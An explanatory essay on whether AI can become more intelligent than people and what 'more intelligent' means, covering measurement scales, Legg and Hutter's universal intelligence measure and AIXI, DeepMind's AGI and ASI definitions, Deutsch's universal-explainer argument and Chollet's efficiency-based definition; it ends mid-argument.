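# Whether AI Can Keep Getting More Intelligent Beyond Human Level, and What "More Intelligent" Means

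## The question and the terms it needs

Each new generation of artificial intelligence (AI) models scores higher on tests than the last, and in several fields the best models now outperform the best people. Researchers disagree about whether this rise can continue without limit, and about what is rising. Some treat intelligence as a quantity, while others doubt that it is one. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines far beyond human ability in 1965, when no machine came close, and researchers can now compare his argument with test results.

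By the middle of 2026, an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. Around the same time, AI settled an important open question in quantum cryptography. Yet people still drove to work, sat at a computer and collected a paycheck. Employment had hardly changed, and productivity was growing at a decent but unexceptional rate. Anyone who had expected a machine smarter than people to transform the world within months needed to explain why it hadn't.

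### Three questions

Part of the puzzle comes from treating three questions as one: whether the measured quantity keeps rising, whether its scale has a maximum, and what benefit each further gain brings.

A good pupil and a pocket calculator can both score fifty on a school test of fifty sums. The calculator is far faster, but the score does not reflect this because fifty is the test's ceiling. A task can have a ceiling too. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, and no amount of intelligence can beat a player who makes no mistakes. On some tasks the ceiling is well short of perfection because part of the error is irreducible. For example, nobody can guess the toss of a fair coin right more than half the time in the long run. When a system's score stops rising, the score alone does not show whether the system has reached the ceiling of the test or of the task.

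The return on an improvement depends on which input and output one measures. Returns are diminishing, in economists' terms, when each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. A laboratory can face diminishing returns from computer time to test scores while its customers get growing returns from test scores to money, because the last few points turn a program that nearly works into one that works.

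"Human level" also needs a definition, because it can mean the level of a typical adult, an expert, the best person alive or an organised team. A model may surpass a typical adult years before it surpasses an organised team.

### How a model improves

A model generation is a set of models that a developer trains and releases as the successor to an earlier set. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 belong to successive generations. Each of these language models is a neural network, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares the network's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Later stages of training reward answers that pass a check or that people prefer.

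Developers have four main ways to get better results. They can use more compute (the amount of computation), which lets them train a bigger network for longer. They can gather more or better data, so that it covers more of the patterns the network will need. They can find better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computation. A method that needs a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the number of chips, so researchers multiply the gains in compute and in algorithms and call the product effective compute. Finally, they can let a trained model run longer on each question, so that it can write out intermediate steps, try several approaches and check its work. This often raises its score without changing the model itself.

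A higher test score does not necessarily mean a better model. The same model can score differently on the same test if it runs for an hour instead of a minute, or if it has a better harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Brock (2026) quotes this rule of thumb in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* in order to attack it. A base-ten logarithm rises by one whenever the number under it rises tenfold, so on Altman's rule each additional step of intelligence takes ten times the total resources. He also holds that the social and economic value of equal steps grows faster than exponentially, which would make even very expensive steps worth buying. Both claims assume that there are equal steps of intelligence.

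### What "superintelligence" means

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) takes this passage as its starting point. In the abstract of his own paper, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the models of 2026.

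Good's definition doesn't need a unit of intelligence, only a ranking that puts the machine far above the cleverest person on everything. Chalmers, a philosopher, openly acknowledges that the explosion argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. One of his illustrations also needs a numerical scale, because each machine builds a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, and a ranking can't measure that difference. Each successor is also twice as fast, and each machine takes two years of its own working time to build the next, so the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on. The total approaches four years, and within that time both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. Chalmers grants that physics would halt the process somewhere, though he thinks it unlikely that human brains are close to the physical limit.

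In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. The word covers only systems that far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. In a later book, Bostrom split the idea into three forms. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to that book, compares them to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

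A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group. Bostrom imagines a planet with present-day technology and a million times the Earth's population. If one person in ten billion has Newton's ability, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. A quality superintelligence thinks better thoughts, and would surpass people roughly as people surpass chimpanzees, which would not learn algebra even with more time or more companions.

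These forms differ in how easily they can be quantified. Speed has units, and Grace supposes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Anyone can count the minds in a group, but their output need not grow in proportion. A commenter on the guide used this point against Bostrom's example of a crowded planet, reporting that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter had not put the data online, and another reader thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems, so the figure is weak evidence at best. Grace sees no obvious way to multiply quality by any factor. For Chalmers, a machine that only gets faster has not become more intelligent.

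### Ranks, steps and ratios

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of which conclusions the numbers on a scale can support. His paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry.

| Scale | What the numbers fix | Permitted rewriting | Example | Meaning of "twice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | None |
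| Interval | Order and the size of gaps | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Only for gaps |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and ratios, from a true zero | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | Plain |

Temperature shows why the middle row matters. The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is double ten, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Equal differences stay equal on both scales, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30 whichever scale is used.

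An ordinal scale gives the order of things but not the size of the gaps between them. For example, mineralogists use the Mohs scale to rank minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz, and diamond is one step above corundum, but by Brock's figures corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

A modern IQ is a deviation score, which measures how far a person falls from the average of a reference group. Test makers set the average at 100 and usually set one standard deviation, the common measure of spread, at 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The scale has no zero that represents an absence of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. If the bell curve held that far up, an IQ of 200 would belong to about one person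 in 77 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive, so the score is useless for a machine more intelligent than any human.

It is uncertain whether IQ points at least mark equal gaps in intelligence. Stevens thought intelligence tests gave ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales". His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark beside them.

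This matters for Altman's rule. Suppose that three models trained with 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute score 1, 2 and 3. Returns seem to diminish steeply, since each extra point takes ten times as much compute. But if the scores only rank the models, they could just as well be 10, 100 and 1,000, which rise in proportion to compute, or 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, which show accelerating returns for the same models. Claiming or denying that intelligence itself shows diminishing returns therefore requires at least an interval scale. Brock has a similar complaint about Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which ranked GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, and then extended the line. School grades put children in order, but it takes a further argument to show how far apart the grades are.

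Some statisticians object to using Stevens's scheme as a set of rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software readopted it without answering earlier criticisms. Stevens himself allowed that averaging ordinal scores often "leads to fruitful results". Averaging a model's test scores to see whether it beat its predecessor is therefore not a serious mistake, but neither the criticisms nor Stevens's allowance gives IQ a true zero.

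A more radical objection is that Stevens required too little of measurement. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argued that a quantity must be additive as well as ordered. For example, the longer of two lengths consists of the shorter plus the difference between them, and the parts can be joined in any order. In symbols, whenever *a* is greater than *b* there is some *c* of the same kind such that *a* = *b* + *c*, and these sums obey the rules *b* + *c* = *c* + *b* and *a* + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *b*) + *c*. Michell adds that a continuous quantity must also have no gaps. Only an attribute with this structure has ratios that an instrument could measure.

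Whether an attribute is additive is a matter of fact, and Michell holds that researchers must investigate it before they claim to measure the attribute. For example, a listener might judge the step in loudness from tone A to tone B equal to the step from P to Q, and the step from B to C equal to the step from Q to R. If steps in loudness add, the listener must also judge the step from A to C equal to the step from P to R. If the listener doesn't, the hypothesis that they add fails. Michell charges that psychologists skipped this work and went straight to building instruments. Charles Spearman, who pioneered the measurement of general intelligence in 1904, tested how many abilities lie behind performance on a task but never tested whether those abilities were quantities. Of the 44 books in which Michell found a definition of measurement, 39 defined it much as Stevens did, as assigning numbers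 or the like to things by some rule.

None of this proves that intelligence is not a quantity. Michell points out that the evidence that temperature and density are additive is entirely indirect, and some statistical models of test answers do check additivity, though only together with other assumptions. It is sensible to conclude only that "twice as intelligent" has no meaning until someone defines it. The available definitions, such as half as many errors, twice the speed or tasks that take a person twice as long, are all different.

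Each of those is a claim about capability, that is, about what a system can be shown to do on stated tasks. Capability is a narrower notion than intelligence and a safer one to use. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and being told that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. A stated task at least makes clear who did what and with which resources.

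### Four positions

Some people think AI can keep getting more intelligent indefinitely, because each generation of models will be better than the last at building its successor. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) calls this almost the default story of AI progress. Others, including the AI researcher François Chollet, think that intelligence itself has an optimum and that clever people are already fairly near it. A third group thinks the limit lies in the world, because noise, chaos and missing data restrict what any intelligence can extract from it. A fourth accepts that the gains in intelligence are real but thinks the results are held back by other inputs, such as experiments, machinery, permits and the time people need to change how they work.

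More than one of these views can be true, and different ones can hold for different tasks, but they predict different things. If intelligence has an optimum near the human level, models should level off a little above the best people, even where the information is complete and anyone can check the answer. If the world sets the limit, they should level off where information is scarce or noisy and keep improving elsewhere. If other inputs limit progress, models' scores should keep rising while the output of firms and laboratories lags. The situation in mid-2026 fits this last prediction, but it would look much the same if the models were too new to have had their effect. The open-ended view is the hardest to confirm, because scores that are still rising could be just below a ceiling.

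## The universal measure of intelligence and the case against a stop at human level

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a definition of intelligence that gives "twice as intelligent" a meaning and sets a maximum on the scale. They reviewed earlier experts' definitions and kept what they took to be the common core, an agent's ability to reach its goals in many different environments. They then turned this into a formula that applies to any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program.

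### How the score works

An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Rewards take the place of instructions because some agents, such as dogs, can't understand a task explained in words. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time.

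The formula for the score is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

The agent, *π* (pi), is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and rewards. An environment, *μ* (mu), is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer called the reference machine. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

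Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. Someone asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

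A toy version of the measure with three environments shows the arithmetic. In the first, a player presses one of two buttons a hundred times and earns 0.01 for each press of the left one. In the second, each press earns 0.01 if it differs from the press before. The third is a game of chess against a strong opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win. The two agents are a simple learner that records which actions earned rewards and a chess program that presses buttons at random in the first two environments. The complexities assigned to the environments are invented, and real ones would be larger.

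| Environment | *K* in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 + 0, which is about 0.138. The chess program scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.079. A perfect agent would score at most 0.157. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple learner because it too fails to exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

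Unlike an IQ, this score doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. Once the reference machine is fixed, twice the score means twice the expected reward.

The universal measure gives complex environments very little weight. If a machine masters an environment of 100 bits in which it used to earn nothing, its score rises by at most 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that an agent's performance on environments simpler than this almost completely determines its score, even though almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits. A machine's score could therefore flatten while the machine went on mastering harder and harder tasks, so diminishing returns on this scale are partly a result of its design.

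### AIXI and the top of the scale

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It combines a method of prediction with a method of planning.

The prediction follows a scheme the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a prior probability in proportion to 2^(−*K*). After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule, which favours the hypotheses that made the observation likely. Suppose AIXI knows that it faces one of the two button games above. Their weights of 1/8 and 1/32 become probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. AIXI presses left and gets nothing. The first game would have rewarded that press, so its probability drops to zero and AIXI alternates from then on.

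Solomonoff's method needs little evidence. When it predicts a sequence of bits that some program generates, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, as Leike and Hutter recount in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

AIXI plans by considering every sequence of future actions and every response the environment might give. It weights the responses by its current probabilities and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward. Planning matters when the best long-term action brings little reward at first. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives much more than resting. An agent that looks only one step ahead never chooses to climb.

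No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to try all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which. Even if *K* were computable, there would be too many possible futures to plan over in practice.

Leike and Hutter prove that machines can nevertheless get arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Their version of the score gives later rewards less and less weight, so an agent could store, for example, AIXI's first million moves in a table, do anything afterwards, and still score almost as high as AIXI. The proof shows that such a table exists, but nobody knows how to fill it in. They also prove that the maximum is below 1, because one of the computable environments gives no reward no matter what the agent does. So on this definition intelligence has a maximum that no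 machine can reach, and a better machine is always possible.

### Objections to the measure

The most damaging objection is that the score depends on the choice of reference machine. If a different machine had the rules of chess built in, chess might take only 2 bits to describe, while the two button games took 6 and 8. The chess program would then score 0.26 and the learner 0.017, reversing their order even though neither agent had changed. The score therefore can't even rank agents until someone chooses a reference machine.

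Legg and Hutter point out that changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, equal to the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Those bits matter little for the complexity of a long text, but they matter a lot for the intelligence score, because a hundred extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2^100.

Leike and Hutter construct an extreme case of the problem, a reference machine that gives a very simple description to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain rule of behaviour brings zero reward forever. An AIXI that uses this machine follows the rule as long as the reward is tolerable, so it never learns that the hypothesis is false. If the rule is a way of predicting bits that gets only one in three right, AIXI does worse than random guessing. When intelligence is measured with an ordinary reference machine, an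 AIXI of this kind can score close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

The usual reply is to pick a simple, natural machine and see whether the results make sense. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the definition into a practical test by drawing random programs from one such machine. The results stayed much the same under several minor changes to the machine. But that was the only machine tried, and the paper describes the result as one data point. No one has found a principled way to choose a machine. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt, which ranked machines by how easily they imitate one another and failed because the mathematics had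 no stable solution.

Another objection is that nobody cares about most computable worlds, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to usefulness in this one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, suggests restricting the set to tasks of present or future human interest. A strict restriction would void many of AIXI's guarantees. A milder option is to choose a reference machine on which the interesting worlds are simple, which gives them more weight. This uses the measure's dependence on the reference machine, the first objection, to address the second, but it gives up the claim that the measure is independent of any point of view.

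A third difficulty is that AIXI is defined as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real machine runs on hardware inside its environment, which can damage or alter it. AIXI can't represent this possibility correctly, because its hypotheses include only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. For the same reason, none of its hypotheses describes a situation in which it meets another AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains.

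The obvious fix is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same method it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even when the environment gives a reward of 1 for the action "1" and 0 for the action "0". Some sequences of actions would keep the agent from ever learning this pattern, though it may never choose them. A more promising fix extends the hypotheses to machines that can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that consult it. The agent is then included among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so they can't say what it would do if it could improve itself.

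These repairs make AIXI a better model of a real agent, but they don't make the measure suitable for rating products. On the question of limits, the measure shows only that general ability can be defined without reference to people, and that nothing in the definition changes at the human level. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale, and suggest that humans might not rank far above some learning algorithms.

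### A standard for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use the measure loosely, to describe a continuum from simple programs through people to AIXI. They mark two regions on it. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large organised groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

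Under the second standard, an ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. The technology is limited to 2010 because people with better tools can do more, and without a cut-off the experts could build an ASI and ask it for the answer. This is a much higher bar than beating the best individual. A system that matched human experts at everything, without surpassing them, would fall between the two definitions.

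The authors think it unlikely that AI will level off around the human level, at least if one counts what large groups of AI systems can do together. Their reason is that digital systems have several advantages over brains that grow with computing power:

- They can take in and put out information faster. A language model can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, either by running each step more quickly or by running more steps at once.
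- They can have far larger working memories and memorise much of the internet.
- They can move to better hardware, perhaps even while running.
- They can be copied exactly, along with everything they have learned.
- They can share experience directly, so that what one copy learns can go into the others.

A familiar argument for why these advantages should matter is that evolution built the human brain under severe constraints. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the switches on a chip operate billions of times a second. A data centre can fill a building and draw millions of times as much power as a brain. If these constraints set the human level of intelligence, it would be a coincidence for machines to stop there too.

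The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that evolution never selected human brains for their ability to innovate. He notes that people made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, so in a typical generation nobody benefited from inventing anything. Evolution instead favoured people whose brains were good at preserving what their parents knew. If he is right, there is even less reason to think that human brains are near the best possible design for making discoveries, although Deutsch himself draws a different conclusion.

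But the argument removes only one reason for a stop at human level, and there could be others. Machines have their own constraints. For example, moving data between chips can take longer than computing with it, and adding more chips makes this worse. Evolution's constraints may also have been useful. Genewein and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people have to form compact models of the world and of each other because they speak and read so slowly, and that a machine with a fast connection might never need to.

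Training data could also stop AI at human level. Today's models learn largely from what people have written, and Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, argues that this may confine them to human concepts, a limit he calls the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the same quantity of text, but with nothing beyond pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that it would work out general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, so their view is an intuition rather than a result. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that models can go beyond what any person has proved, but mathematicians had already posed the problems, so solving them is a poor test of whether a machine can invent new concepts.

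The authors argue that a barrier of this kind would stop individual systems but not groups of them. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined factor of 11.25. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. Each copy of a model running today could then be replaced by ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive. Even if no single copy were a genius, an organisation of millions of them might outdo any human organisation.

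This is plausible for work that divides into parts, such as checking a million chemical compounds, but less clear for a problem that depends on one idea. By the report's definitions an AGI matches the median person, and adding more median people to a physics department does not improve its physics. The authors expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, which helps, but they admit that nobody knows how well large groups of similar models work together or on which problems. Their confidence about collectives therefore depends on an untested assumption about teamwork, and they claim less about individual systems.

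### Why brute force is not enough

In theory, more computing power always brings more intelligence, so making AI more intelligent is a matter of paying for more computing power. Researchers have designed programs that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve the longer they run. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence.

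There are about a thousand different strings of 10 bits, a million of 20 bits and a billion of 30 bits. A machine that tests every possible program as an explanation of its observations must therefore double its work for each extra bit of complexity. This resembles Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, with intelligence measured in bits of complexity.

Practical systems avoid this by searching selectively. A chess engine examines a tiny fraction of the possible continuations because it has good ways to guess which ones matter. Built-in assumptions like these save a lot of computation, but if they rule out the right answer, no amount of extra computing will find it. The paper therefore predicts that individual systems will need new ideas as well as more hardware. In practice, the logarithmic law describes what happens when researchers add only hardware.

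### What no machine can do

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would bind any ASI, however clever. The table below puts them in plainer terms.

| Source of the limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, and unlimited computing speed or storage in a finite space with finite energy |
| Real time | Getting the result of a slow experiment early when no simulation is accurate enough |
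| Physical manipulation | Building every conceivable arrangement of matter, or building anything instantly |
| Ignorance | Exact prediction from incomplete or imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Solving every case of certain problems exactly in a feasible time |
| Logic | Proving every mathematical truth, or telling for every program whether it will stop |

All of these limits apply to people as well, and none is a reason for machines to stop at human level. It is also unclear from the list whether an ASI could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. The limits in the middle rows probably matter most in practice. For example, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow.

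The limits from complexity theory are the easiest to misread. One example is a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 quadrillion possible trips, and nobody knows a method that solves every long list exactly in a feasible time. Most complexity theorists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a superintelligence won't find one either.

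But this applies to exact answers in the worst case. Most real lists of cities are easier, and a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest is usually good enough. Ordinary software finds very good routes through thousands of cities. The same is true of chess. Genewein and colleagues think an ASI won't be able to play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large to search, but it doesn't need to play perfectly to beat everyone.

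A useful limit would have to show that a problem is hard even for someone who accepts approximate answers and only needs to solve typical cases. According to the paper, theory has much less to offer here. For many problems of interest, it may even be impossible to know how good an approximation can get without looking for one. Worst-case results therefore rule out a perfect solver for all problems, but not a machine that is far better than people at nearly every problem people have.

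### Deutsch's universal explainers

In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible because a computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so a computer can do what a brain does. But he thinks the same principle prevents machines from being fundamentally more intelligent than people.

Deutsch's argument starts from the claim that all thinking is computation. Any computer with a certain basic set of operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Human brains have that set, so a person can think anything an AGI can, and the two can differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch adds that people will be able to make up the difference by using the same hardware to speed up their own thinking. He therefore rejects the idea that superintelligent machines could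 be to people as people are to insects. In Bostrom's terms, he accepts that speed superintelligence is possible but denies that quality superintelligence is.

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel objected that people already differ too much for this to be right. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey and can't reliably total a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, the differences come from people's software, by which he means their ideas, interests and culture. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin and whose brain doesn't prevent him from learning it, but who will never want to enough to do it.

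Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share. That is possible, but he couldn't name the trait, and Patel's explanation that brains differ in ability is simpler. The exchange doesn't refute Deutsch's claim about what people can do in principle, but it suggests that the claim predicts little about what they will do in a lifetime.

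Others have attacked the comparison with computers itself. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online forum thread, points out that a universal computer has unlimited memory and will accept any program. People have limited memories, and nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program into it. The commenter concludes that a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind. For example, a person could never finish a proof that takes ten thousand years to read, even if each line is easy.

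A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. Another contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* recalls that in kindergarten he could have learned every basic operation a computer performs. He could then have worked through any program step by step, with no idea what it was for. Deutsch's premise about computers supports the claim that a person with enough time and paper could carry out a superintelligent machine's program by hand, but it doesn't imply that the person would understand the result or could have written the program.

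Deutsch would answer that today's AI systems are not the kind of machine he has in mind. He wrote in 2019 that all progress in AI had come from narrowing the range of a program's possible "thoughts". That fairly described chess engines, but it doesn't fit the general-purpose language models that followed. More recently, in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he rejected a test for AGI that Altman had proposed. He said human thinking is mainly choosing one's motivations, which a test of outputs can't detect.

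Deutsch's view, even if correct, is compatible with most of what Genewein and colleagues expect. They judge ASI by what a system achieves and how quickly, so a machine could meet their standard just by having more speed, memory and copies. People could catch up only if they could add hardware to their own minds as easily as engineers add it to a data centre, which they can't do at present.

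## The ARC tests and the claim that intelligence has an optimum

Legg and Hutter's universal measure counts the reward an agent earns, whether the agent learned how to earn it or its designers built the knowledge in. François Chollet considers that distinction essential. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can get a system to any level of skill at a fixed task by programming in the answers or giving it unlimited practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, whereas a chess program's skill is evidence of its programmers' intelligence.

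Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He presented this as a definition that could guide research, not as the only valid one. To put it into practice, he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system over a set of tasks is:

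*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ], summed over every *C* that leads to skill *θ*

*θ* (theta) is the level of skill that counts as having learned the task, and *ω* (omega) is the value the measure's user places on learning it. *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and *p*(*C*) is the probability that the learner goes through it. Practice that doesn't lead to *θ* adds nothing, so a learner who succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit.

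The fraction compares three amounts of information, each relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. *P*, for priors, is how much of that program the learner's initial state supplies. *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information that the learner gets from practice. Repeated material adds to *E* only until the learner has absorbed it, so *E* is higher for a slow learner that needs more repetitions. *GD*, or generalisation difficulty, is the part of the program that the learner would still lack if it had only its initial state and the simplest program that fits the practice examples. It is zero when the test only repeats the practice.

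Suppose that Ann and Ben learn a new card game. Both start with a fifth of the information a good strategy requires, and each game contains 0.04 of useful information that they have not yet absorbed. Ann plays well after 20 games and Ben after 45. A third player is a program whose builders gave it almost the whole strategy in advance. The numbers are invented, and *ω*, *θ* and the chance of success are all 1.

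| Player | Games | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 45 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Program | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

All three end up playing equally well. Ann scores twice as high as Ben because she reaches the same skill with half as much information. The program needs the least practice but scores lowest because its builders left it almost nothing to learn.

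"Twice as intelligent" has a meaning on this scale only for a chosen set of tasks with chosen values. Nobody can compute the score exactly or run AIXI, because no general method finds the shortest program.

### The claim of an optimum

In a March 2026 post, quoted in blogger Alex Towell's reply *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet wrote that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but that people can already get most of this from external tools.

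This argument holds only if the ratio has a maximum, people are near it, and speed and memory don't count as intelligence.

The 2019 formula more or less implies a maximum. A learner that doesn't guess can get a solution only from what it knew at the start and what it learned from practice. For example, nobody, however intelligent, can work out the last two digits of a stranger's phone number from the others. If the learner ends up with the shortest program for the task, *P* and *E* must add up to at least about 1. *GD* can't exceed 1, so the fraction can't either. This argument is only a sketch, because a learner can reach the same skill with a longer program, but the idea is sound.

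Even if intelligence has a maximum, people may be far below it. An engine's efficiency is also a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and the first commercial steam engines were far below theirs, turning only about 1 per cent of the energy in their coal into work.

If people score 0.9 out of a possible 1, a perfect learner would need only 10 per cent less information than they do to reach the same skill, but if they score 0.1, it would need 90 per cent less.

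The main reason to think people are close to the optimum is that they need so few examples to learn. Towell accepts this argument, noting that people scored about 85 per cent on ARC while AI systems with far more data did worse. But this compares people with the AI systems of the time, which have since improved, rather than with the best possible learner.

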